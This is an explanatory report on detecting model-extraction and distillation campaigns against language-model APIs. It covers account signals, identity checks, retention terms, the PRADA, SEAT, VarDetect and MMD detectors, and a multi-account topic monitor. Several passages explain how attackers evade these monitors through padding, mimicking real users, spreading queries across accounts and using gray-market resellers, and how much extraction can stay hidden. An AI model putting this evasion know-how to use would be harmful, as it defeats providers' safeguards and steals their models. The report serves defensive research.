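A new account that uses its full limit right away is suspicious because most customers start small. They write some code, test it on a few examples and send more traffic once it works. An operator replacing a banned account already has working software and can reach the limit within minutes. A business moving a finished product from a competitor can do the same, and providers want to win such customers. A short conversation with the customer, or a check on whether the product exists, could tell the two apart.

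Enterprise-scale throughput, meaning traffic at the level of a large organisation, stands out when the account belongs to an individual or a company with no visible product. The provider can compare an account's tokens per minute with those of other customers on the same plan, but it needs to treat batch jobs separately because they are supposed to arrive all at once.

All three patterns concern heavy use by one account, and legitimate businesses can also produce them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) therefore advises companies to combine account, payment, network and request data. It also suggests rehearsing the response to account abuse and stolen credentials. Checking for the three patterns should work best against shared subscriptions and small pools of busy accounts, such as Zhipu's. It would probably have missed OpenAI's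 July case, where the average user sent only a few matching prompts.

### Identity checks at sign-up

Stricter identity checks make each additional account harder to obtain. OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for API customers who wanted certain advanced models and features, including summaries of the model's reasoning. Someone at the organisation had to submit a government-issued identity document from a country where OpenAI offered its API, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. To verify 4,000 organisations within 90 days, an extraction campaign's operators would need identity documents from 4,000 people.

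Anthropic took a narrower approach in February by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, where it had seen the most fraud. An ordinary account with any provider may require little more than an email address, a phone number and a payment card.

Resellers can pay to get past many of these checks. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* summarises research by the think tank ChinaTalk into a market where specialists handle nearly every step. Account farms open accounts in bulk, verification platforms supply phone numbers and identity brokers create false credentials. Some participants exploit people who provide their biometric data, which could get an account past a face scan. The research relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and nobody has independently verified some of its claims.

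An identity check shows at most that a real person took part in opening the account. That person may then give the API key to someone else. The provider can repeat the check when an account's use changes sharply, for example when a small developer's account suddenly runs at full capacity from a different country. Many companies rent servers abroad, so such a change justifies asking the customer about it but not banning the account.

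According to the same research, Claude tokens sell in this market for as little as 10% of the usual price. A reseller paying full price would lose money at that rate, so it must use free credits, education and company discounts, shared subscriptions or stolen cards, or substitute cheaper models. Limiting free credits could therefore hurt resellers without requiring customers to show a passport.

Identity checks also burden honest customers. Some developers have no acceptable document, and others don't want to give a face scan to an AI company or its contractor. Toner notes that providers must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. OpenAI limits the burden by asking for documents only for particular models and features, including those whose outputs distillers most want.

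### Zero data retention and providers' terms

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, don't want an AI provider to keep their text. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed the request. It can still run a classifier on each request before deleting the text, and it keeps the customer's identity, payment details and request times. But if it later discovers a suspicious prompt template, it can't search the customer's earlier prompts for it.

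Providers usually approve these customers individually, and so know more about them than about someone who signed up with a card. This makes a false identity less likely, but it doesn't help when someone steals a customer's API key. The provider could ask such customers to let it keep a few numbers for each account, such as the share of requests that a classifier marked as suspicious, so that it would still have a warning sign without storing the text.

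For ordinary API customers in 2025, OpenAI's terms allowed it to keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Anthropic generally deleted them within 30 days, but could keep classifier-flagged text for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven. Google kept Gemini API traffic for 55 days for abuse monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered zero data retention to approved customers. Providers often revise these terms, so rule-makers should check the current versions before relying on these periods.

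A 30-day limit would barely have covered the 27 days of OpenAI's July case. It would not have covered the 45 days in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba, unless Anthropic had flagged the early traffic in time to keep it. Early detection, even if rough, can therefore help a provider preserve evidence for a better analysis later, as well as stop the campaign.

### Cloud platforms and aggregators

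When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, the cloud company may hold the identity and payment records. In 2025 Amazon said that Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, did not store customers' prompts or share them with the models' makers. A model's maker would therefore depend largely on Amazon to notice extraction through Bedrock.

An aggregator can look like one very large customer with varied interests. To tell its users apart, the provider can ask the aggregator to attach a stable code for each end user to every request. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both have a field for such codes. The code need not contain a name, and an honest aggregator can supply it easily. Because a dishonest aggregator can invent a new user for every request, the provider should check whether codes reappear over time, as real users tend to return.

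The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators correlate activity across their services to reveal campaigns that none of them could see alone. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Companies could compare card or phone numbers without exchanging customer lists by converting the numbers into codes with a common secret key and looking for matches. A match would still need careful handling, since the card could be stolen or the phone number could belong to a verification platform with thousands of users.

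### Privacy law on keeping prompts

Privacy law limits how much data a provider can keep to close these gaps. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires, but it doesn't set a number of days. It recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, which gives a provider a reasonable basis for keeping payment and network records, though the provider still has to weigh that interest against the rights of the people whose data it keeps. Face scans that confirm someone's identity fall under stricter rules.

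Keeping prompts is harder to justify than keeping payment records because prompts often describe people who are not customers. A clinic's prompt, for example, may contain a patient's history. The provider normally handles that text on the clinic's instructions, so it needs its own legal justification to analyse the text to protect its models. Keeping every prompt for a year in case one is part of an extraction campaign would be difficult to defend. A provider has a better case if it deletes most text quickly, keeps suspicious traffic longer, and restricts which employees can read it.

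## Testing one account or one batch of traffic

A provider that has kept its customers' prompts, or embeddings of them, can check whether the prompts look like someone's training set. The check doesn't depend on payment cards or network addresses, so it can work even on an account with no visible link to any other.

The check relies on differences between how ordinary users and distillers choose their queries. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers tax questions through the provider's API. Its users repeatedly ask about the same few deadlines and forms, often with misspellings. Someone distilling the model's knowledge of tax law wants to cover the whole subject without much repetition, so they might work through a list of topics and put each question into the same template. A few hundred of their questions have a different mix of subjects and wording from the chatbot's.

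### Early detectors for image classifiers

Researchers first built detectors like this for image classifiers, models that take a picture and return a label. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for early attacks on these models. The attackers had few real pictures, so they altered the ones they had in small, controlled steps and recorded how the labels changed. PRADA measures the distance from each new picture to the nearest earlier one that came from the same customer and got the same label. Juuti and colleagues expected an ordinary customer's distances to roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. An attacker's fixed step size instead produces many nearly identical distances, which appear as spikes in the distribution.

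Once a customer's queries have produced more than 100 distances, PRADA discards the extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for a normal distribution. The test gives a score between 0 and 1, with a low score meaning a poor fit. PRADA raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold the provider chooses.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, with no false alarms. Both attacks began with 100 real images, so the alarms came within 30 queries of the switch to altered ones. A slower attack that began with random images took 5,560 queries to catch.

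The results were worse on a model that reads traffic signs. A threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one attack completely, because the attack's larger steps happened to produce distances that fitted the bell curve. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries. It also caused many false alarms in a simulation of a self-driving car that photographed each sign 30 times as it approached. The car's pictures came in tight groups, so their distances didn't fit the curve either.

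Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew PRADA's exact rules would have to send at least 3 to 10 dummy queries for every useful one to avoid an alarm. They also acknowledged that an attacker could defeat PRADA, which examines each customer separately, by splitting the queries among enough accounts.

Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner introduced another per-account detector, SEAT, in 2021. It uses a neural network trained to recognise when two pictures are variations of each other, and flags accounts that send too many such pairs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes SEAT as relying on a difference in "similarity structure" between extraction queries and innocent ones. In its original tests, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent accounts, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. That increase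 is a serious obstacle for someone with a handful of accounts, but a smaller one for operators who buy thousands.

PRADA and SEAT compare a customer's queries with each other. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes VarDetect, which compares them with the model's training data. VarDetect keeps each user's 100 most recent pictures and uses a neural network to turn each one into 32 numbers. It measures how far the group as a whole is from the training pictures and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. It evaluates pictures as a group because innocent users also send the occasional odd picture, and an alarm for each one would overwhelm the security team.

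In one test, attackers with 100,000 queries tried to copy a traffic-sign model by sending it unrelated photographs. Their copy reached 94% accuracy when nobody stopped them, but only 7% when VarDetect blocked them at the first alarm. VarDetect was less effective against attackers who sent altered images of real traffic signs, reducing their copy's accuracy from 90% to 54%.

VarDetect also had trouble with diluted attacks, in which extraction queries make up a small share of an account's traffic. On a model that recognises clothing, it caught attackers when 15% of their queries were malicious but missed them at 5%. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but the one tested already flagged innocent users who sent images of clothing types the model hadn't learned. Later image detectors were faster but still protected models with one narrow job. *FDINet* (2023), for example, needed only 50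 queries to raise an alarm on a traffic-sign model.

### Why these methods transfer poorly to text

PRADA and VarDetect depend on features of image classifiers that large language models lack. PRADA sorts queries by the label the model returned, but a language model returns free text. VarDetect checks whether queries resemble the training data, which makes sense for a model that only classifies traffic signs. But a general-purpose language model's training data covers most of what people write about, so nearly any prompt will resemble some of it.

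The attackers' queries also differ. PRADA was good at catching pictures that an attacker had altered by a fixed amount, but people who extract from language models can use ordinary sentences. PRADA had this weakness with images too. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated an attack that sent ordinary pictures from other datasets and found PRADA unsuitable for detecting it.

Liu and colleagues tested how well several older methods work on text. In its original form, PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of innocent query streams and 49.0% of extraction streams. SEAT flagged 14.3% of innocent users and 15.0% of attackers. An alarm from either would give a provider almost no information. The researchers also tried DATE, which looks for unusual individual texts. Given one extraction query and one innocent query, it would rate the extraction query as more unusual 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

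Extraction queries can be more alike than normal traffic if they follow a fixed template, or more varied if they sweep across many subjects. Liu and colleagues therefore adapted SEAT to raise an alarm when a batch contains too many or too few pairs of similar queries. Detection of pure extraction traffic rose from 64.3% to 100%, but false alarms rose from 7% to 13%.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

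Liu and colleagues propose a detector that measures how much a new batch of queries differs, in any respect, from a batch of past innocent queries, so nobody has to guess in advance what extraction looks like. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which VarDetect had used for pictures. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed MMD in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* as a general way to tell whether two samples come from the same source. One of their applications was checking whether biologists could safely combine measurements from two laboratories.

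The test works on the queries' embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Let *x*₁ … *x*ₘ be the lists for the *m* queries in batch *X*, and *y*₁ … *y*ₙ the lists for the *n* queries in batch *Y*. The estimate of the squared MMD is:

MMD²(*X*, *Y*) = [1 / *m*(*m* − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + [1 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − [2 / *mn*] Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

The function *k*, called a kernel, gives the similarity of two queries. A common choice is *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²), where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the distance between the two lists. This equals 1 when the lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly it falls. The condition *i* ≠ *j* excludes each query's comparison with itself from the sum.

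The formula adds the average similarity within *X* to the average similarity within *Y*, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two batches. If the batches come from the same source, a query from *X* should be about as similar to the queries in *Y* as to the rest of its own batch, and the result should be close to zero. If they come from different sources, the similarity between the batches is lower and the result is positive.

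Suppose each query is a single number and σ is 1, so the kernel is exp(−(*x* − *y*)² / 2). The table compares the batch {0, 1} with a distant batch and then with an overlapping one.

| Batches compared | Similarity within the first | Similarity within the second | Average similarity between them | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} | 0.6065 | 0.6065 | 0.0395 | 1.13 |
| {0, 1} and {0.5, 1.5} | 0.6065 | 0.6065 | 0.7430 | −0.27 |

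The within-batch similarity is always exp(−½), or about 0.6065, because the two numbers in each batch are 1 apart. The four similarities between the distant batches are exp(−4.5), exp(−8), exp(−2) and exp(−4.5), which average about 0.0395. So the estimate for those batches is 0.6065 + 0.6065 − 2 × 0.0395, or about 1.13.

The result can be negative, even though the true squared MMD can't be, because the formula only estimates it from a sample. When two batches come from the same source, the true value is zero, so an estimate that is correct on average must sometimes fall below zero to balance the times it falls above. In the example, the numbers in the overlapping batches happen to be closer to those in the other batch than to the others in their own. Including each number's similarity with itself, which is always 1, would raise the estimate to 0.12 and ensure that it is never negative, but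 would overstate the difference on average. A negative score means that the detector has found no sign of a difference.

MMD can detect differences between two sets of queries even when the average query is the same. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a bell curve and a more sharply peaked curve that have the same mean and variance (spread). With a suitable kernel, such as the one above, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This helps detect extraction because a campaign might cover the same subjects as ordinary customers, but more evenly.

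### Setting the threshold from innocent traffic

Liu and colleagues use a small, publicly available embedding model. They average four kernels so that the result depends less on any one bandwidth. The four bandwidths are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the median distance between innocent queries.

To set the threshold, the provider needs a pool of past queries that it believes to be innocent. It draws two batches at random from the pool, calculates the MMD² between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The results show how much innocent batches differ by chance. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these 1,000 values, which only 5% of them exceed. The provider doesn't need examples of extraction, which it may not have when a new method appears.

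When a new batch *T* arrives, the detector compares it with *L* innocent batches *R*₁ … *R*_L and averages the results:

*s*(*T*) = (1/*L*) Σ MMD²(*R*ₗ, *T*)

It flags the batch if *s*(*T*) is above the threshold. Liu and colleagues set *L* to 20.

A threshold at the 95th percentile should give false alarms on about 5% of innocent batches, but the detector's rate was only 0.3%. Most of the gap comes from averaging each new batch's score over 20 reference batches. With one reference batch, the rate was 5.3%. Averaging removes much of the random variation from the score, but the threshold still comes from single comparisons, which vary more. The default setting is therefore stricter than the 95th percentile suggests. In a test on five datasets, moving the threshold to the 90th percentile raised false alarms from 0% to 1.6%, and raised detection from 74.4% to 83.6% for batches in which extraction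 made up 5% of the traffic.

The calculations are cheap. Testing 300 batches of 1,500 queries took under seven minutes, including the time to embed them.

### Results on fourteen pairs of datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of datasets, each with one set of extraction queries and one of normal queries. Most of the extraction queries imitate published attacks on older language models that classify text or answer questions about a passage. These queries consist of Wikipedia text or random words taken from it. Another set contains reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, and another contains queries exploring a model's medical knowledge. The normal queries include film reviews, news stories and yes-or-no questions. For the medical pair, they come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

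For each pair, Liu and colleagues used 80% of the normal queries as reference data and kept the rest for testing. Each traffic window held 1,500 queries. They tested 50 windows of only normal queries, 50 of only extraction queries, and 50 for each of four mixtures of the two, then repeated everything with three random seeds. The table gives the averages for MMD and three of the six older methods they adapted to the same task. Mahalanobis distance measures how far each query lies from the centre of the normal queries, allowing for how spread out they are.

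| Method | False alarms | Detection at 5% extraction | At 10% | At 25% | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

MMD clearly beats the adapted PRADA and SEAT, since it has fewer false alarms and detects at least as much extraction at every mixture. Mahalanobis distance detected more of the most diluted attacks than MMD, but it also flagged about one innocent window in seven. A fairer test would compare the two methods' detection rates at the same false-alarm rate.

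Detection rates also varied widely around these averages, depending on the datasets. When extraction queries made up 5% of a window, or 75 of 1,500 queries, MMD caught every window that contained the fixed template. It caught only 4% of windows when the extraction queries were Wikipedia text and the normal ones came from SQuAD or BoolQ, two collections of questions about Wikipedia passages. At 10% extraction, it caught 61% of windows with SQuAD and 51% with BoolQ, compared with at least 99% for every other pair of datasets. So detection depends heavily on how closely the extraction queries resemble a service's normal traffic.

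### Attackers who adapt, and contaminated reference data

An attacker who knows about the detector can choose queries that look more like innocent traffic. Liu and colleagues tried two versions of this against a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When extraction queries made up 5% of the window, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one version and 78% with the other. Detection stayed at 100% once they reached 10%.

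The more innocent-looking queries also made worse training data, and the copied model's accuracy fell from 76% to about 67% in both cases. Guessing would get about half the reviews right, so the attacker lost roughly a third of the copy's gain over guessing. But this is one small task, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attackers could search a larger pool of queries or rewrite queries in the style of real users.

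Contaminated reference data is a more serious problem. The method assumes that the provider's past traffic contains no extraction queries, but an extraction campaign may have run for months without the provider noticing. Liu and colleagues mixed extraction queries into the reference pool and recalculated the threshold, using a single random seed.

| Extraction queries in the reference pool | False alarms | Detection at 5% extraction | Detection at 10% extraction |
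|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When 10% of the reference pool is extraction traffic, the detector treats a window with 10% extraction as normal because it has the same mixture as the pool. It flags nearly all windows with no extraction, because they differ from the pool. It also flags 63% of windows with 5% extraction, but only because they contain less extraction than the pool does.

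If an extraction campaign makes up the same share of past and present traffic, new batches will match the reference traffic and the detector will not flag them. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from a trusted set of queries and controlling what is added later. The provider could draw that set from customers whose business it has verified. It would still need to update the set as customers change how they use the model, and each update could let extraction queries in.

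### What the results do not establish about production traffic

The 0.3% false-alarm rate was measured on innocent traffic far more uniform than a provider's. In each pair, the innocent test queries and the reference queries come from the same dataset, so film reviews are compared with film reviews. The test windows also overlap heavily. Fifty windows of 1,500 queries would need 75,000 queries to avoid overlap, but BoolQ has only about 16,000 questions, and the test windows could draw on only a fifth of them. A higher rate on live traffic would therefore be unsurprising. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports a rate of 11.6% on real chat logs with a threshold meant to give 1%.

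None of the 14 pairs includes an innocent customer with an unusual job. The retailer that sends 100,000 product descriptions in one template would look very different from a provider's general traffic, and MMD would flag it even though the difference has nothing to do with extraction. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), which simulates campaigns against AI services, describes the opposite problem. Its simulated distillation sessions overlap with those of innocent users such as a "diligent autodidact", someone working through a subject on their own. It concludes that no single indicator is decisive and that a provider has to analyse sessions over many days.

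A provider could reduce false alarms by comparing each customer's traffic with that customer's past traffic. The retailer would look normal from its second batch onwards, but so would a distiller who had sent the same kind of query since opening the account. Comparing customers with others in the same industry avoids that problem, as long as the provider knows what each customer does and has enough honest customers in each group.

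The extraction queries are also simpler than those in the 2026 campaigns. Liu and colleagues did not test tool use, multi-turn conversations, or the full range of languages and subjects that a provider handles. Their embedding model accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, whereas a coding agent's request can run to many thousands. If the provider embedded only the start of each request, it might compare the standard instructions that coding tools send and miss the task.

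Testing all of a large provider's traffic together would probably miss even a campaign as large as Alibaba's, which peaked at 3 million exchanges a day. On a service that handles a billion exchanges a day, that would be only 0.3% of the traffic, and MMD already performs poorly at 5%. The provider needs to test smaller groups in which extraction could make up a larger share, such as single accounts or the clusters that account linking produces.

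Liu and colleagues found that MMD caught nearly all pure extraction traffic even in windows of 100 queries, but needed larger windows for diluted traffic. When extraction made up 10% of the traffic, detection fell from 93.6% with windows of 1,500 queries to 4.8% with windows of 100.

At the average rates in the published campaigns, one of Zhipu's accounts would have taken about nine hours to fill a 100-query window, and one of the Alibaba accounts in the June letter would have taken about four days. If the Alibaba account had mixed its extraction with other work, the provider might have needed 1,500 queries. The account would have taken about 58 days to send that many, longer than the 45 days the letter covers. In OpenAI's July case, the average user would have needed 50 days to send even 100 matching prompts, but OpenAI traced only four weeks of activity.

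## Finding a campaign spread over many accounts

When a campaign sends only a few requests from each account, no account has enough for a reliable test, so the provider has to test accounts in groups. If payment cards, network addresses and timing don't link the accounts, the provider has to choose the groups using only the queries.

Khilar, an independent researcher, examined the case of a campaign spread over many accounts in October 2026. In the study, a provider monitors a population of accounts one week at a time. An attacker controls some of them and sends about as many queries from each as an innocent account sends, so query volume doesn't reveal which accounts are the attacker's. The provider wants an alarm that sounds in weeks with a campaign and in at most 1% of weeks without one, along with a short list of accounts for staff to review.

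### From queries to a suspicious group

The monitor starts by giving each account a topic fingerprint. It embeds every query and, for account *a*, calculates sums of the form

ρₐ(ω) = Σ exp(−*i* ω·φ(*x*))

where φ(*x*) is the embedding of query *x*, ω is a randomly chosen direction, *i* is the square root of −1, and the sum runs over the account's queries. Each term is a point on a circle, at an angle that depends on the query's position along ω. Queries on one topic have similar angles, so their points add up to a large total. Points from varied queries mostly cancel. Repeating the sum for 300 random directions shows which subjects an account keeps returning to.

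The monitor then compares the fingerprint with the traffic of the preceding four weeks:

*y*ₐ = *S*^(−1/2) (ρₐ − *n*ₐμ) / √*n*ₐ

Here *n*ₐ is the account's number of queries, and μ and *S* are the mean and covariance of the fingerprint of a single ordinary query. The formula subtracts the fingerprint expected from *n*ₐ ordinary queries and rescales the difference, which gives the account's deviation from recent traffic. The comparison period moves forward each week to keep up with gradual changes in what people ask about.

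Next, the monitor builds a matrix with a row and a column for every account. The entry for two accounts is large when their deviations point the same way. If 50 accounts are working through the same collection of mathematics problems, the entries between them form a block of raised values. The monitor looks for such a block by computing the top eigenvector, the set of account weights that best captures a single shared pattern. It then picks the smallest group of accounts that holds half the total weight.

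In this form the matrix has a weakness. Its diagonal compares each account with itself, so one innocent person who asks about nothing but chemistry can outweigh a whole campaign. The attacker can make this worse by padding, which means mixing ordinary prompts into each account's traffic to shrink its deviation. Khilar's remedy, called hollowing, removes each account's comparison with itself and scales every deviation to the same length:

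*R* = Δ^(−1/2) (*YY*ᵀ − Δ) Δ^(−1/2)

The rows of *Y* are the accounts' deviations after subtracting the week's average deviation, and Δ is a diagonal matrix of their squared lengths.

As a simplified example, suppose deviations have only two components, mathematics and chemistry, and the monitor does not subtract the weekly average. A group's strength is the eigenvalue of its pattern, and the monitor picks the strongest group.

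| Accounts | Deviation | Strength before hollowing | Strength after hollowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chemistry student | 6 in chemistry | 36 | 0 |
| Three colluding accounts | 2 each in mathematics | 12 | 2 |
| The same three, half padded | 1 each in mathematics | 3 | 2 |

Before hollowing, the student wins in both cases. After hollowing, the student matches nobody, and padding makes no difference here because it changes the size of the colluders' deviations but not their direction. In real traffic, the ordinary prompts used as padding also randomly shift the direction somewhat, so padding still helps the attacker a little.

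The monitor scores the chosen group by how tightly its queries cluster at a broad scale compared with a fine one. A group scores high if its queries concentrate on a subject without being near-copies of each other. Khilar expected this to pick out distillation datasets because their makers remove duplicates, but the experiments contradicted that explanation: adding four rephrasings of each problem cut detection only from 88% to 80%. The score was useful instead because it compares two properties of the same group, so it stays fairly stable as the population changes.

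Finally, the monitor compares the score with the scores from whole past weeks and raises an alarm if it exceeds their 99th percentile. It uses whole weeks because shuffling past queries among accounts to simulate innocent traffic would break up school classes and company teams, making real weeks look suspicious by comparison. Even genuine past weeks become outdated. Thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks.

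### The most coordinated innocent users

Khilar's central claim is that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of innocent users in the same week. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problem, and a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts. A monitor will therefore always find some group that stands out more than the rest, even when there is no campaign.

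For a monitor that works this way, the claim is close to a definition of its threshold, as Khilar acknowledges. The claim is useful in practice because a provider can measure innocent coordination without any examples of extraction. One measure is the top eigenvalue of the hollowed matrix, divided by its value after shuffling queries among accounts. This ratio was 1.14 in one period of the logs Khilar studied and 2.22 in a later one, so a provider can't rely on a single measurement.

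If innocent users sometimes behave exactly like the campaign, no test of their queries can do well. Suppose such a group appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, independently of everyone else's traffic. A test that detects the campaign with probability *P* must also sound the alarm with probability *P* when the innocent group appears, because the two kinds of week are statistically identical. That alone produces false alarms in π*P* of ordinary weeks. To keep false alarms at or below α, the provider needs

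*P* ≤ α/π

If α is 1% and a matching innocent group appears in one week out of five, the test can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Better embeddings would not change this. If matching groups appear in less than 1% of weeks, the bound is above 100%, so it does not limit the detection rate.

Imperfect imitation delays detection but doesn't prevent it. The best possible test needs on average about ln(1/α)/*D* weeks, where *D* is the relative entropy between weekly scores with and without the campaign. *D* measures how much evidence an average week supplies. For α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so detection takes between four and five weeks if *D* is 1, and about 46 weeks if better mimicry reduces *D* to 0.1.

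An attacker who wants to stay hidden can send the kinds of prompt that real users send, but choose useful ones slightly more often. Khilar works out how many extra useful queries this allows. In the chat logs, 1.48% of queries fell in the region useful for copying mathematical ability, so *p* = 0.0148. A campaign that sends 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks sends *n* = 19,680 in all, and about 291 would be useful even if it copied innocent traffic exactly. The number it can add without giving itself away is about

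√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*n* ln(1/α)) = √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605) ≈ 51

That makes about 342 useful answers from nearly 20,000 queries. The square root appears because the number of useful queries in innocent traffic of this size varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 17, and the attacker can hide an excess of roughly three standard deviations. With four times as much traffic, the attacker could hide only twice the excess, although the 291 would also grow fourfold.

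This calculation assumes that the monitor already knows which accounts to watch. For a monitor that doesn't, Khilar considers an attacker whose accounts pose as people who mainly ask about mathematics. In a population of 100,000 accounts, about 14 of these accounts could go unnoticed for twelve weeks. The number is small because only 0.25% of innocent accounts in the logs fit that description in a given week. More could go unnoticed if the provider had many mathematics students among its customers.

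### Tests on real conversations

Khilar tested the monitor on English conversations from WildChat, treating each scrambled network address as an account. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million user messages sent between April 2023 and April 2024, repeatedly adjusting the design after seeing results on the same 24 weeks. Those results are probably too favourable, so Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024.

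In each test, 50 colluding accounts replaced innocent ones and together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or roughly 33 each. Their prompts came from public training datasets. The table gives results from the development weeks, before Khilar added hollowing, with thresholds meant to give false alarms in 1% of cases.

| Detector | False alarms | Mathematics problems | Programming tasks | Broad mix of instructions |
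|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar's group score | 0.7% | 93% | 62% | 1% |
| Shift in the whole population's traffic | 4.1% | 71% | 46% | 0% |
| MMD | 11.6% | 60% | 32% | 1% |
| One account at a time | 5.3% | 1% or less | 0% | 0% |

Judging accounts one at a time failed, as expected given the matched volumes. MMD, the comparison of query batches that Liu and colleagues proposed, gave far more false alarms than intended. With every threshold adjusted afterwards to give exactly 1% false alarms, MMD caught 58% of the mathematics campaigns and the group score caught 80%. A provider can't make that adjustment because it would need to know in advance which weeks contain no campaign.

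The last column shows that the detectors almost never caught a broad mix of instructions. This is a serious weakness, because a company needs such a mix to copy a model's general abilities.

Khilar tested the mathematics campaign again on the 17 untouched weeks, with and without padding. In the padded campaign, half of each account's prompts were ordinary ones from real users. The ranges below cover two embedding models and two ways of choosing the population.

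| Detector | False alarms | Unpadded campaign | Half-padded campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group score without hollowing | 1.0–1.8% | 86–90% | 0% |
| Group score with hollowing | 0.3–1.9% | 100% | 50–96% |
| Hollowing, with up to 20 groups scored | 0–2.5% | 97–100% | 0% |

Hollowing made detection effective against padding. Scoring many groups instead of one removed that benefit, because the threshold then had to allow for the highest of 20 innocent scores. Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the false-alarm rate they aim for.

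Seventeen weeks are too few to measure a 1% rate precisely. Khilar took many samples from each week, but samples from one week share homework deadlines and news events, so they are not independent. In the development weeks, hollowing produced no false alarms in 960 samples, but those samples came from only 24 weeks, so the true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 12%.

Without hollowing, 94% to 100% of the accounts on the monitor's shortlists were colluding, but the shortlists included only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, or about 6 to 15 out of 50.

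It also detects unusual shifts of topic, whatever their cause. Coordinated accounts sending GSM8K, a set of human-written school math problems, triggered the alarm more often than accounts sending machine-generated problems. Innocent groups that ran GSM8K through 3 or 10 accounts to evaluate the model triggered it in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. On the untouched weeks, the hollowed version flagged every ten-account evaluation and 34% of the three-account ones. A provider cannot tell from the queries whether a customer wants to evaluate the model or train on its answers.

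### What a hidden campaign can learn

A campaign that escapes detection may have had to send prompts so poor that the answers are of little use for training. To measure this, Khilar trained small student models on the prompts and answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested them on 400 GSM8K problems. The main student, SmolLM2-360M, solved 3.5% of them before this training.

| Campaign, 3,000 queries | Gain in percentage points |
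|---|---|
| Mathematics dataset | 10.4 |
| Mathematics dataset, half padded | 7.6 |
| Machine-written problems that resemble users' prompts | 4.4 |
| Real users' prompts, half of them mathematical | 2.2 |

The last two campaigns evaded every detector in the main comparison. The more effective one achieved 42% of the gain from the openly detectable campaign. A language model produced its prompts by rewriting mathematics problems in the style of real users, but a classifier could still identify most of the rewrites. After Khilar selected for the convincing ones, the campaign's prompts were only as varied as a set of about 151 distinct prompts.

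The monitor also falls far short of the theoretical ideal on the campaign built from real users' prompts. Half of that campaign's queries were useful, compared with 1.48% in normal traffic. If innocent queries were independent of each other and the accounts to watch were already known, about three queries would be enough to detect such a difference. The working detectors caught the campaign in at most 4% of the untouched weeks, mainly because they had to find the accounts first.

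Covert extraction could exceed the 42% figure, which is based on one small student model and two training runs. The gains from hidden campaigns were between 4 and 18 extra problems out of 400. The model that wrote the disguised prompts had just 1.5 billion parameters, and a leading model could probably write much more convincing ones.

Disguised requests can also be as useful for training as undisguised ones. A Qwen student that already had some mathematical ability gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and no more from 900, and padded or natural-looking prompts worked as well. Khilar concludes that such a student was mostly learning the format of the answers. A company that already has a strong model and needs only a few good examples may therefore lose little by disguising its requests.

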